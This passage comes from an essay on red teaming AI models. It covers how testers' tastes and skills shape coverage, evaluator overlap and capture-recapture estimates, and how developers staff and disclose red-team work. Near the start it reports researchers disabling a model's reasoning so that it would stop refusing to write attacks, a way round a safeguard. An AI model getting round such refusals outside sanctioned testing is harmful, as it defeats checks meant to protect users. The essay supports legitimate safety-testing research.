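Automating the attack removes some human dispositions, since a program doesn't get bored or upset, or stop when the pay seems too low. But models can refuse to write attacks. GLM-4.7-Flash refused when it could reason first, so Feffer and colleagues turned its reasoning off. Otherwise, its refusals would have reduced coverage in the same way as a squeamish tester avoiding a topic.

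With AI testers, many other preferences come from the people who set up the program. In the persona experiments, the researchers chose the seed prompts and the kinds of risk, and decided what counted as a suitable persona. They also gave the persona-writing model example personas they had written themselves, and *PersonaTeaming* warns that this may have primed it. The model tended to invent experts even when asked for ordinary users, so the researchers had to repeat the request emphatically.

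The scoring step also favours personas whose skills match the request, so a chemist would probably score higher than a yoga instructor on a question about chemicals. That makes sense if the aim is a high success rate, but a yoga instructor's clumsy question about mixing cleaning products might expose a failure that the chemist would never find.

People also decide what counts as success. Feffer and colleagues chose the judge model and its cut-off of 6. Another choice would have given different rates, since automated judges often disagree on borderline replies. Someone still has to check the judge's ratings, so the problems of threshold and desensitization remain. The researchers who read some of the outputs found accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

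Automation can also concentrate human influence. A few dozen people made most of the attacks in Anthropic's crowd, but an automated exercise with one set of instructions may reflect the preferences of a single author. Running more attacks doesn't help much. If k authors each write a set of instructions and the program makes N attacks in total, the error in the measured success rate, in log-odds, is roughly:

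error² = σ² / k + 1 / (N × p × (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate, and σ is how much results typically vary from one author's instructions to another's. A rough value for σ is 0.144, Feffer and colleagues' figure for the remaining differences between templates. At a success rate of 17%, the two terms are equal after about 340 attacks. Beyond that, the choice of author contributes more error than chance does, and only adding more authors can reduce that error. The true σ may well be larger, since the estimate leaves out the variation that the analysis attributed to examples and definitions.

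The formula measures only the success rate, not coverage. A lone author may never think of a particular subject, as Anthropic's crowd never thought of malicious code, and the program could then run any number of attacks without testing that subject.

Written instructions have one advantage over a tester's private tastes: other people can read and rerun them. A developer could ask ten people with different politics, jobs and tolerance for disturbing material to write instructions or personas from the same brief, then give each set to the same AI attacker. This would hold the attacker's skill and persistence constant, so if the writers' traits predicted which failures it found, that would be direct evidence that disposition affects coverage. The writers' knowledge would still vary, so the developer would need to measure that too.

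## How coverage grows with each added evaluator

Ten people writing instructions for the same AI attacker would probably find more failures than one person would. How many more depends on how much their findings overlap. Usability researchers have studied this kind of overlap since the early 1990s. Usability evaluators look for features of a product that confuse or obstruct its users, such as a button with a misleading label. Several evaluators usually examine the same product separately and then merge their lists, so researchers can compare what each one found.

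### How little evaluators agree

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. The evaluators found 93 problems in total, of which only 20% were found by all four and 46% by just one. Because everyone watched the same tapes, the differences arose in recognising and reporting problems, not in choosing what to try.

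Experienced professionals also report different problems from one another. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) gave nine of them recordings of moderated sessions. On average, each reported 33% of all the problems the group reported. Identical lists would have given 100%, and lists with no problems in common would have given 11%.

*The evaluator effect* (2003), by Hertzum and Jacobsen, reviews eleven studies of three common evaluation methods. Average agreement between two evaluators who used the same method on the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. Agreement is the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number that at least one found. Evaluators differed in what they found whether they were novices or veterans, whether the problems were trivial or severe, and even when the method had strict procedures. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute this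 to vague ideas of what users want to do, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. All three leave room for personal taste, though better instructions could reduce it.

Evaluators with the same tastes can still have low agreement. Suppose two identical evaluators each independently have a 10% chance of finding any given problem. Together they will find about 19% of the problems, but they will have only about 1% in common, so their agreement will be about 5%, the bottom of the range in the review. Showing a lasting difference requires following the same people across several products. One such comparison found a correlation of 0.57 between the number of problems people found in one interface and the number they found in another. Some people therefore consistently find more problems, but the correlation doesn't show whether they consistently find different kinds.

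Skill accounts for part of this. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) found that evaluators with more relevant expertise caught more problems. For a telephone banking system, the average non-specialist found 22% of the problems, the average usability specialist found 41%, and the average specialist who also knew that type of interface found 60%.

### The formula for added evaluators

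Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, proposed a formula for the number of different problems that i evaluators will find:

found(i) = N × (1 − (1 − p)^i)

N is the number of problems in the product, and p is the chance that one evaluator finds an average problem. Each evaluator misses that problem with probability 1 − p, so all i evaluators miss it with probability (1 − p)^i. The formula also applies to tests in which researchers watch ordinary users, with i as the number of users.

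Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to data from eleven studies, and it matched nearly all of them closely. At the average p of 0.31, five evaluators find 84% of the problems, which supports a popular rule that five users are enough. But the formula predicts an average, and a particular group can do much worse. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) reports a test with 60 users. Some random sets of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. Every set of ten found at least 80%.

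The formula uses a single detection rate, as if all problems were equally easy to find. Nielsen and Landauer knew that they aren't, but argued that one rate could still describe the whole set because the independent random processes they assumed add up to another process of the same kind. That is true of the total number of detections, including repeats, but the number of different problems found grows more slowly because evaluators keep finding the easy ones again.

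In their largest dataset, 15 users of an office program ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user. The last user in any order adds only the problems that nobody else had, so, averaged over every possible order, the 15th user added 76/15, or about five, new problems. The fitted formula implies about 3.3, so it understates how quickly new problems were still turning up at the end, even though it fits the data almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

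### Testers with opposite strengths

Suppose an AI model has 20 failures: ten of kind A, such as abusive replies, and ten of kind B, such as dangerous medical advice. Tester X likes looking for abuse and finds each A failure with probability 0.6 and each B failure with probability 0.1. Tester Y prefers looking for dangerous medical advice, and the two probabilities are reversed. Each finds seven failures on average, so a manager has no reason to prefer either one.

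Two X testers working separately will find 84% of the A failures (1 − 0.4²) and 19% of the B failures (1 − 0.9²), or 10.3 failures in total. An X tester and a Y tester will together find 64% of each kind (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or 12.8 in total. Nielsen and Landauer's formula, using the average p of 0.35, predicts 11.6 for either pair.

| Testers | All X | Half X, half Y | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
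| 4 | 13.2 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 19.9 | 19.7 |

Four testers with mixed tastes find more than ten who all share X's taste.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule. They had methods such as testing and inspection in mind, but the mathematics is the same for people:

P(both miss a failure) = (first tester's average miss rate) × (second tester's average miss rate) + covariance

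The covariance is positive if the two testers tend to miss the same failures and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. X misses 40% of A failures and 90% of B failures, an average of 65%. For two X testers, the covariance is 0.0625, so together they miss 0.65² + 0.0625, or 48.5%, of the failures. For X and Y, the covariance is −0.0625, so together they miss 36%.

When a team uses the same method twice, the covariance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every failure is equally hard to find. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the coverage of a team of similar people and underestimates the coverage of a team whose strengths are opposed.

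Real testers can be almost as uneven as X. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares AI models with a conventional scanner for security flaws in code. One version of Claude found everything on the scanner's list in 10 of 17 classes of flaw, and nothing in four others. The list consists of the scanner's own findings, so the comparison can't show which flaws the scanner missed. But if a model scores zero on a class of flaw, running it again is unlikely to help much.

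### When variety does not help

A tester with different tastes still has to be reasonably good. Suppose Y finds A failures with probability 0.1 and B failures with probability only 0.2. X and Y will then find 6.4 of the A failures and 2.8 of the B failures, a total of 9.2, which is fewer than the 10.3 that two X testers find. The covariance is still negative, but too small to make up for Y's lack of skill.

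One X tester leaves an average of four A failures and nine B failures unfound. A second X would find 4 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 3.3 of these on average. If Y still finds A failures with probability 0.1, Y must find B failures with a probability above 0.32 to add more than a second X would. At 0.32, Y would find about 4.2 failures working alone, compared with X's seven, so a tester who finds 40% fewer failures alone can add as much to the team as a second X.

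Adding variety helps little if a team is already varied, or if its testers' tastes differ in ways unrelated to the failures, such as whether they like mornings or evenings.

After ten X testers, an average of 3.5 B failures remain, and the original Y would find 2.1 of them. A manager who has only X testers won't see this. Each new X adds fewer failures than the one before, and an eleventh would add about 0.35, so the model would seem to have few failures left.

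### What bug bounties show

Bug bounties provide data on much larger crowds. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,358 reports of security flaws in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 in Firefox. In the versions that most people use, only about 9% of each browser's flaws received a second, independent report.

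Such low overlap could arise even if some hunters look in the same places. Developers fix many flaws within days, after which nobody can find them again in an up-to-date browser. Programmes also don't usually pay for duplicates, so a hunter who suspects that someone else has reported a flaw has little reason to report it too. Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days, which Atefi and colleagues take as a sign that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and the rest can stay hidden for a long time.

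Outside bug hunters and company staff reported different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, the most common flaw in internal reports was a program reading or writing beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported a program using memory it had already given up. About 79% of outsiders' reports concerned the public version of the browser, compared with 50% of internal reports. Personal taste could contribute to these differences, but staff also have different tools, duties and access.

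Neither group necessarily looks where attackers do. In Firefox, 62.5% of the flaws attackers had exploited were of critical severity, compared with 25.8% of those outsiders reported. Outsiders also reported relatively few flaws in the component with the most exploited flaws. These differences are tentative because Firefox had only 18 exploited flaws.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, make a stronger claim for variety. They studied 35 programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bug bounties for other organisations. The number of bugs found in a programme grew in proportion to the number of hunters raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many hunters found about 2.14 times as many bugs. But individual hunters found it increasingly hard to add to their totals in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person has a particular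 mix of skills and mindset, which soon stops turning up new bugs but complements what others bring. They advise programmes to put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping those who have done well.

The advice is sensible, but the data don't establish the reason given for it. Under Nielsen and Landauer's formula, doubling the evaluators of one product less than doubles the findings. The HackerOne figures compare different products, and a company with a lot of flawed software and generous rewards will both attract more hunters and have more bugs to find. Hunters may also leave a programme because a better-paid one has opened. Maillart and colleagues themselves found that new launches reduce reports to older programmes.

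### Estimating what everyone missed

If two testers' lists overlap heavily, it is tempting to conclude that they have found nearly everything. Capture-recapture estimation turns this idea into a number. Biologists developed it to count animals, as Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains with frogs. Catch 41 frogs in a pond, band them and let them go. A week later, catch 62 and find that six have bands. If about a tenth of the second catch has bands, then the 41 banded frogs should be about a tenth of all the frogs in the pond. The estimate is:

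N = n₁ × n₂ / overlap = 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424

In red teaming, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failures that two evaluators find, and the overlap is the number that both find. With two evaluators, Nielsen and Landauer's method of estimating N, the total number of failures, reduces to the same calculation, but with the average of n₁ and n₂ in place of each.

The estimate assumes that the population doesn't change, that the two catches are independent and that every frog is equally easy to catch. Testers with strong tastes violate the last assumption. Two X testers share a taste, so their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. On average, they find seven failures each and have 3.7 in common, which gives an estimate of 49 / 3.7, or about 13, when there are really 20. Together they have found 10.3, so the estimate implies that fewer than three remain, when 9.7 do.

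X and the original Y also find seven failures each but have only 1.2 in common. The estimate is 49 / 1.2, or about 41, so the pair with better coverage appears to have missed far more.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested capture-recapture estimates of defect counts on inspections by NASA professionals of eight documents whose defects were already known. The estimates were mostly too low, as with the X testers, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

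The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs when one source tends to contain what the other lacks. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate the number of citations in a body of mathematics from two lists, one of citations by label and one of citations by name. An author needs only one form of citation, so the lists overlapped little and the estimate was too high.

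Small numbers cause a separate problem, which a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman reduces:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1

In simulations, El Emam and Laitenberger (*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, 1999) found that this version was the best guide to whether two inspectors' work needed repeating. It gives estimates of about 13 for the two X testers and about 28 for X and Y, so it is useful for the mixed pair but can't reveal the X testers' shared taste.

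The estimates improve with more testers. For teams of four or five, Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of failures found by exactly one of k testers, multiplies it by (k − 1)/k and adds the result to the total found. Four X testers find 13.2 failures, about 4.5 of which are found by only one tester, so the estimate is 13.2 + 4.5 × 3/4, or about 16.5. For two X and two Y testers, the estimate is about 24. Both are much closer to 20 than the estimates from pairs.

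### Counting the failures of an AI model

The number of failures in an AI model isn't fixed, unlike the number of defects in a 17-page document, because one weakness can produce harmful replies to endless variations of a request. Geer recalls the security expert Bruce Schneier asking whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Removing one flaw is real progress if there are six, but makes no noticeable difference if there are six thousand. A model's failures are certainly dense if we count individual prompts, but the kinds of failure may be sparse enough for each discovery to matter.

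A developer can make N finite by listing kinds of failure in advance. Twenty risks in ten languages would give 200 combinations, and the developer could count how many of them produced a failure. But the count would leave out any kind of failure nobody had listed.

Counting also requires someone to decide when two testers have found the same failure, because red teamers' findings have no exact identifiers. If one tester gets a model to insult an elderly man and another gets it to mock a retired nurse, that could count as one failure or two. Treating different failures as the same increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, while splitting one failure into two does the opposite. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs. In one simulated setting, the 95% interval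 contained the true number about 95% of the time when each action had an exact identifier. When he matched records by what the action did, the interval contained the true number only 40% of the time, and nothing in the results revealed the error.

Theodoro also found that adding a different kind of source can correct the estimate. In a live test, outages made two logs lose records at the same time. With those logs alone, the interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a record of the state the agents left the system in raised this to 269. Complaints from ordinary users might help a red team in a similar way, since users don't choose their requests the way testers do.

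Models also vary from run to run. The security company Snyk (2026), which sells the scanner in the comparison above, had Claude check the same code five times with the same instructions. Of 161 findings that weren't on the scanner's list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. Separating a tester's taste from chance would therefore take several sessions per tester, just as raters need to judge the same outputs twice.

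Some of the one-off findings may be false alarms, which also distort the estimate. If each X tester reports three harmless outputs that the other doesn't, both lists grow to ten while the overlap stays at 3.7, and the estimate rises from 13 to 27. Testers who copy one another lower the estimate by adding to the overlap. A developer who fixes the model between two testers' sessions raises it by removing failures the second tester would have found.

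One way around these problems is to plant failures, so that the developer knows their number and kinds. Briand and colleagues trace this approach in software to the 1970s, and note the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which would make any estimate of the total too low. But planted failures could still show whether testers have lasting strengths. A developer could train a model to fail in 20 known ways, let each tester work on it for several sessions, and see whether the person who found the abusive replies in the first session kept finding them and missing the medical advice.

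## How AI developers choose and direct red teamers

Public documents suggest that developers mostly choose red teamers by expertise, language and location. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the fullest accounts. A developer that knew its testers' lasting strengths could build a team around those instead.

### How OpenAI recruits and instructs outside testers

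OpenAI's own staff choose the first areas to test, because they have seen earlier results and know roughly what a new model should be able to do. They then recruit outside testers to match those areas. For GPT-4, they prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that the model would act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were more concerned with misinformation and bias. Outside testers can refine or extend the list of areas once they start.

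Ahmad and colleagues want testers with "diverse perspectives and worldviews", but they suggest varying only profession, education, gender, age, location and language. They don't describe asking candidates about their politics or morals, or screening them for temperament or tolerance for disturbing material. The members of a team could differ on all six characteristics and still vote alike and enjoy the same kinds of attack.

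What testers can find also depends on which version of the model and which interface developers give them. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but some of the findings will be out of date by the time the product is ready. Testing a released product shows exactly what users encounter, but users are already exposed to any failures testers find. A programming interface lets testers send many prompts by script, which favours people who can code, while a consumer app encourages testers to behave like ordinary users.

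To discover new risks, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions. For more structured testing, it may specify the subject, the kind of attacker to imitate and the format of the findings. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. A sensible list of topics would have included all three, so these findings are only weak evidence for giving testers freedom. Testers of GPT-4o's voice mode, however, found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, a problem few people would have thought to list in advance.

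Testers record their findings, often with a risk rating and notes on how they chose it. OpenAI's staff then decide whether each example breaks a policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. A tester with a low threshold for calling an output unacceptable can report more examples, but the company decides which count as failures.

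Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming is expensive, that its results become outdated as models change, and that it can harm testers psychologically. As models become more capable, the people judging them also need more expertise. Ahmad and colleagues worry too that early access gives testers with research or business interests an unfair advantage. Those interests could also influence what a tester looks for, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

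### What recent system cards disclose

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card or model card describing its abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports that more than 100 outside testers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, worked in four phases between March and June. Only ten took part in the first phase, which used an unfinished version. For its o1 models later that year, OpenAI chose the fields to be tested and asked experts in them to look freely for new risks, so the experts decided what to try using their own judgment or taste.

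By 2026, the most precise figures were about automated red teaming. In its safety summary for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using over 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. It described the human red teamers only as "expert humans and external testers" who used diverse approaches. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly mentions "adversarial human red-teaming" without describing the people who did it.

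For its automated tests of Astra, OpenAI took half of the attack prompts from an AI attacker it had not used in training. This attacker should reveal whether the model resists only attacks like those it was trained on. A developer could do the same with people by withholding some testers' attacks from training and checking whether the model resists them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself and that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber abilities and alignment. Anthropic also hires crowdworkers through other companies, and some of these workers do adversarial testing. The section about them covers fair pay and wellness standards but not how the workers are selected. For an earlier model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic had its own policy experts review transcripts of long test conversations.

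Google (2025) described red teaming by internal and external teams, and Google (2026) described testing models and products against its policies on subjects such as child safety and medical information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also describes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. A company that organises testing this way has decided much of what testers will try before any are hired.

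Google's disclosures about testers have drawn criticism. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for outside involvement "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained on his blog, thezvi, that Google had not named the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3, so nobody could ask them to confirm its account. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said on April 2 that one was coming, but it had still not appeared a week later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports some internal safety results but specifies that they come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red teaming.

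No major developer appears to publish data on its testers' politics, personality or tolerance for disturbing material, or to say that it screens for these traits. Companies have good reasons not to identify individual testers, who could face harassment or pressure to reveal what they know, but publishing percentages for a team of 100 would identify almost nobody.

### The 2024 survey of practice

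Disclosure about red teaming was already uneven in 2024, when *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises covered models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six, and only Anthropic released a full set of attacks, from its 2022 crowdwork. No organiser published the complete cost.

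The exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed used handpicked experts, crowds or AI models as testers. Crowd members had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to concentrate on subjects where harmful output was easy to elicit. Experts had fewer limits on their time, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of team biases the findings, but the teams also differed in time and access. They point out that nobody had given a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of time, which would have helped to separate these effects.

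Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues consider this emphasis on disputed harms misguided. It also makes raters' beliefs matter more, because raters with different politics are more likely to disagree about an insult than about a leaked password.

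The survey ends with questions that organisers should answer, including why they included or excluded people, what incentives the testers had and what "biases or blindspots" the team might have. A developer could mention dispositions when answering the question about biases, but the question on diversity covers only demographic characteristics.

### How researchers' interests shape public test sets

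Many researchers test models with ready-made collections of harmful requests, so whoever compiles a collection influences what others try. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had compiled or reused such collections. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

Several people described choices that depended on their own judgment. One selected mostly requests for illegal advice, which he thought more important than fake news about celebrities. Another's team compiled a collection about stigmas, keeping only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 requests from an existing collection because their labels did not fit his understanding of copyright. A fourth disliked rewriting prompts, which he felt contributed little to technology,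 and preferred to work on how models learn.

These accounts come close to showing the effect of domain taste, but it is hard to separate interest from knowledge and career incentives. A PhD student may avoid rewriting prompts because it bores him or because it won't get published. Ten of the 22 had also reused other people's collections, often keeping the original definitions of harm, so one person's idea of what matters can end up in many later studies.

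Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that training shaped how participants saw red teaming. Twenty participants treated it as a search through a vast number of possible prompts, which the researchers link to reinforcement learning. Two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, which the researchers link to language processing. But 14 participants described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing, so at least 12 of them took the search view. Training therefore seems a poor guide to how someone will approach the task. However, both participants who looked for inappropriate content studied conversations of several turns, while only one of the other 20 did.

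None of the 22 participants had red teamed language models with experts from outside computing. One said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Only three participants worked in industry, so the sample can't show how often companies red team without such experts.

### When an employer does not want the finding

A recorded failure helps nobody if the developer ignores it. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who red teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Two of the interviews were pilots. Most participants were men in their twenties, and more than half had under a year of experience.

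Eleven participants said red teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive changes and a delay. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team made up weather disasters while testing forecasting software, and the leaders liked the results enough to consider using them to promote the software. When the team interrupted the system's sensors, the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop.

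The flaws that require the most rework may therefore be the least likely to be fixed. A team that finds 20 failures at a company that fixes a quarter of them will improve the model less than a team that finds ten at a company that fixes most of them. Testers may also respond differently to this pressure depending on their disposition. If a manager hints that reports of architectural flaws are unwelcome, a tester who dislikes conflict may stop making them, while a stubborn one may continue. The interviews include no measurements that would test this.

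Some employers give red teamers little choice about what to test. One participant's team of four checked a chatbot's comments against a list of forbidden words, each member taking a quarter of the list. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand terms. Such lists ensure that someone tries each term, but testers who stick to them will miss harms that don't involve a forbidden word. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender.

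Working closely with the developers can also narrow a search. One researcher thought that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. The expert on the government project had the opposite problem. A manager told testers to use their imagination and avoid published attacks, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed them. If every tester follows such advice, nobody checks whether the fixes work. OpenAI reran old jailbreaks against Astra. This work is tedious and suits a machine better than a person who enjoys novelty.

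One firm recruited for something like an adversarial temperament. It sought out users who were good at causing disruption, placed them among its professional red teamers and gave them disruptive tasks. The tester who described this did not say whether these users found different failures from the professionals.

### Comparing ways to staff a red team

A developer that wants better coverage has several options, most of which affect only one or two of the steps between a failure occurring and being recorded.

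| Measure | Main step affected | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit for expertise | Eliciting, recognising | Usability specialists found nearly twice as many problems as non-specialists | High fees |
| Recruit for lived experience | Trying, recognising | Group members flagged more hate speech but were no better at the attacks they were assigned | Distress, and difficulty recruiting from small groups |
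| Assign topics | Trying | Google DeepMind's testers covered most target groups evenly | Misses topics that nobody listed |
| Leave time for free exploration | Trying | Individual discoveries, but no controlled comparison | Less time for known risks |
| Rotate people | Trying, recognising | Indirect, from bug bounties and experiments on repetition | Training, and loss of experience |
| Separate eliciting from judging | Recognising | Anthropic's attackers and reviewers often disagreed | A second person's time |
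| Hold an open competition | Eliciting | Thousands of successful attacks, mostly from about fifty people | Prizes, and little control over who does the work |
| Use AI testers | Eliciting | AI beat people on tasks that people had set | Computing, and reliance on the authors' ideas |

Assigning topics is the most dependable way to get testers to try a subject they would otherwise avoid, and it is cheap because it requires no new staff. But it can waste experts' judgment. For example, a virologist who has to work through someone else's list may never test for a danger that only she would have thought of.

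A team can assign some sessions to listed topics and leave the rest free, and a rough calculation can help it decide how many to leave free. Suppose each of 20 listed topics contains one failure, and a session on the right topic has a 10% chance of finding it. With 400 sessions, all assigned, each topic gets 20 and the team finds 88% of the failures on average (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the team leaves 100 sessions free, each topic gets 15 and the team finds 79%. It therefore misses about 1.7 more of the 20 failures, so the free sessions are worthwhile if they find at least two failures outside the listed topics.

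With 800 sessions, a team that leaves a quarter of them free misses only about 0.6 of a failure, because it has nearly exhausted the list. A large team should therefore leave more time for exploration than a small one. This assumes that all failures are equally important, which they aren't. If biological weapons are on the list, a developer would want to test that topic thoroughly before leaving any sessions free.

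Paying a second person to judge the results also seems worthwhile. A tester who has spent an hour trying to make an attack work is badly placed to judge whether it did, and may have become desensitized to the material. But the second person lacks the tester's context and may not see why a harmless-looking reply is dangerous. Written notes from the tester, like those OpenAI asks for, would help.

The case for rotating people is weaker because no study cited here tried it with red teamers. A newcomer brings a fresh perspective and possibly different tastes, but takes time to become useful. Moving experienced testers between topics may provide some of the same benefit, and would also limit how long anyone spends on the most upsetting material. Moving them wouldn't help if the whole team shares the same politics or fondness for clever tricks.

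Competitions and AI testers provide many attempts, so they suit questions that someone has already framed. A small, varied team chosen for its range of ideas might frame those questions.

None of these measures shows how often a failure happens in ordinary use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to see how common they are. Field tests could also catch the unhelpful answers that users often complain about but red teamers rarely look for.

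### Selecting people by belief or personality

If disposition affects coverage, a developer might want to ask applicants how they vote or how much gore they can stand, but doing so would cause legal trouble in many places. European data protection law gives special protection to data about political opinions and religious beliefs, which organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. Explicit consent is one exception, but regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely. American disability law restricts medical examinations of job applicants, and a personality test that can reveal mental illness may count as one.

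Applicants' answers would also be unreliable, because anyone who knows that a firm wants liberals, conservatives or people who can tolerate disturbing material can claim to fit the description. Those who answer honestly may fear that a manager will see their answers, and a leaked list of testers' political views could expose the testers to abuse.

Managers who don't measure traits may guess them from appearances. At one Chinese company, men who felt uneasy about testing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers replaced them with women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. The managers apparently didn't take into account the women's own tolerance for pornography. This was unfair to the women and a poor way to select for tolerance.

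A developer can get much of the benefit without asking anyone about their beliefs. It can let testers choose between subjects and record their choices, or give applicants a trial batch of outputs to judge. Both methods reveal behaviour that matters to the job, and a person's ratings on a trial batch predict their later ratings better than the group average does. A rater's politics may still show in the ratings, but a developer that wants raters with different thresholds can select for those thresholds directly, without asking about politics.

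Choosing red teamers for variety can also mean accepting less skilled ones, so it makes sense to set a minimum standard first and look for variety among the people who meet it. The standard should be higher for subjects such as biology, where an unqualified tester may mistake nonsense for a dangerous recipe.

### A trial that a developer could run

A developer could test whether disposition affects coverage with about 100 people, roughly the number who tested GPT-4o. The trial would have four stages:

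1. Fix one version of a model and train it to fail in 20 known ways, including gruesome, political, technical and dull ones.
2. Recruit 96 testers who meet a minimum standard. A week before the test, measure their interest in each subject, tolerance for disturbing material, political and moral beliefs, persistence on a practice task and relevant knowledge.
3. Randomly assign half of them to choose their own topics and half to receive topics drawn by lot. Everyone gets the same general instructions, hourly pay and eight sessions of 45 minutes.
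4. Have independent raters judge the outputs without knowing who produced them, what traits that person has or which group the person was in.

This comes to 768 sessions, or 576 hours of testing. An outside researcher should hold the testers' answers about their traits and give the developer only group results. Testers should be free to skip questions.

Comparing testers who choose their topics with those who don't would help to show how a trait affects the failures they find. Suppose people who like chemistry find more chemistry failures. If this is only because they choose chemistry more often, the link should appear only among testers who choose their topics. If it also appears among the others, something about people who like chemistry makes them better at eliciting or recognising such failures. The knowledge test would then help to separate their interest in chemistry from their knowledge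 of it, though no questionnaire measures everything a person knows.

The developer could also compare each tester's verdicts with the raters' to estimate the tester's threshold and sensitivity. This would show whether people with a high tolerance for disturbing material overlook mild failures, which the studies of repetition give some reason to expect.

Some red teamers will refuse a topic they find unbearable, and they should be allowed to. The analysis should still keep them in their original group and count the refusal as a result. Dropping them would remove squeamish people from the group assigned topics but not from the group free to choose, making the comparison unfair.

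With 48 people choosing their own topics, the trial could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.39 or more between a trait and what people try. That is plausible for the most obvious link, since someone who hates gore will probably avoid it. Subtler effects need more people. To show that a correlation of 0.3 in the free group falls to zero in the assigned group, the number required in each group is roughly:

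n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh 0.3)² + 3 ≈ 167

That means 334 testers in all. A developer could reach this number by repeating the trial with new testers on several models and pooling the results.

A study of these links would also have to choose its main prediction in advance, because four dispositions and four steps give 16 possible links. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one looked statistically significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁶). A good main prediction would be that greater tolerance for disturbing material leads people to spend a larger share of their free sessions on gruesome topics.

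Coverage depends on the whole team, so the last step would be to simulate teams from the test records. A computer could draw thousands of groups of five from the testers who chose their own topics, some with similar dispositions and some with mixed ones, and count how many of the 20 planted failures at least one member of each group had found. This needs no further testing, but the margin of error would still be limited by the sample of 48 real people. The raters should also count unplanned failures, in case the planted ones are unusually easy to find. If teams with mixed dispositions found no more failures than teams with similar dispositions and equal average skill, the developer would have little reason to consider disposition when hiring.
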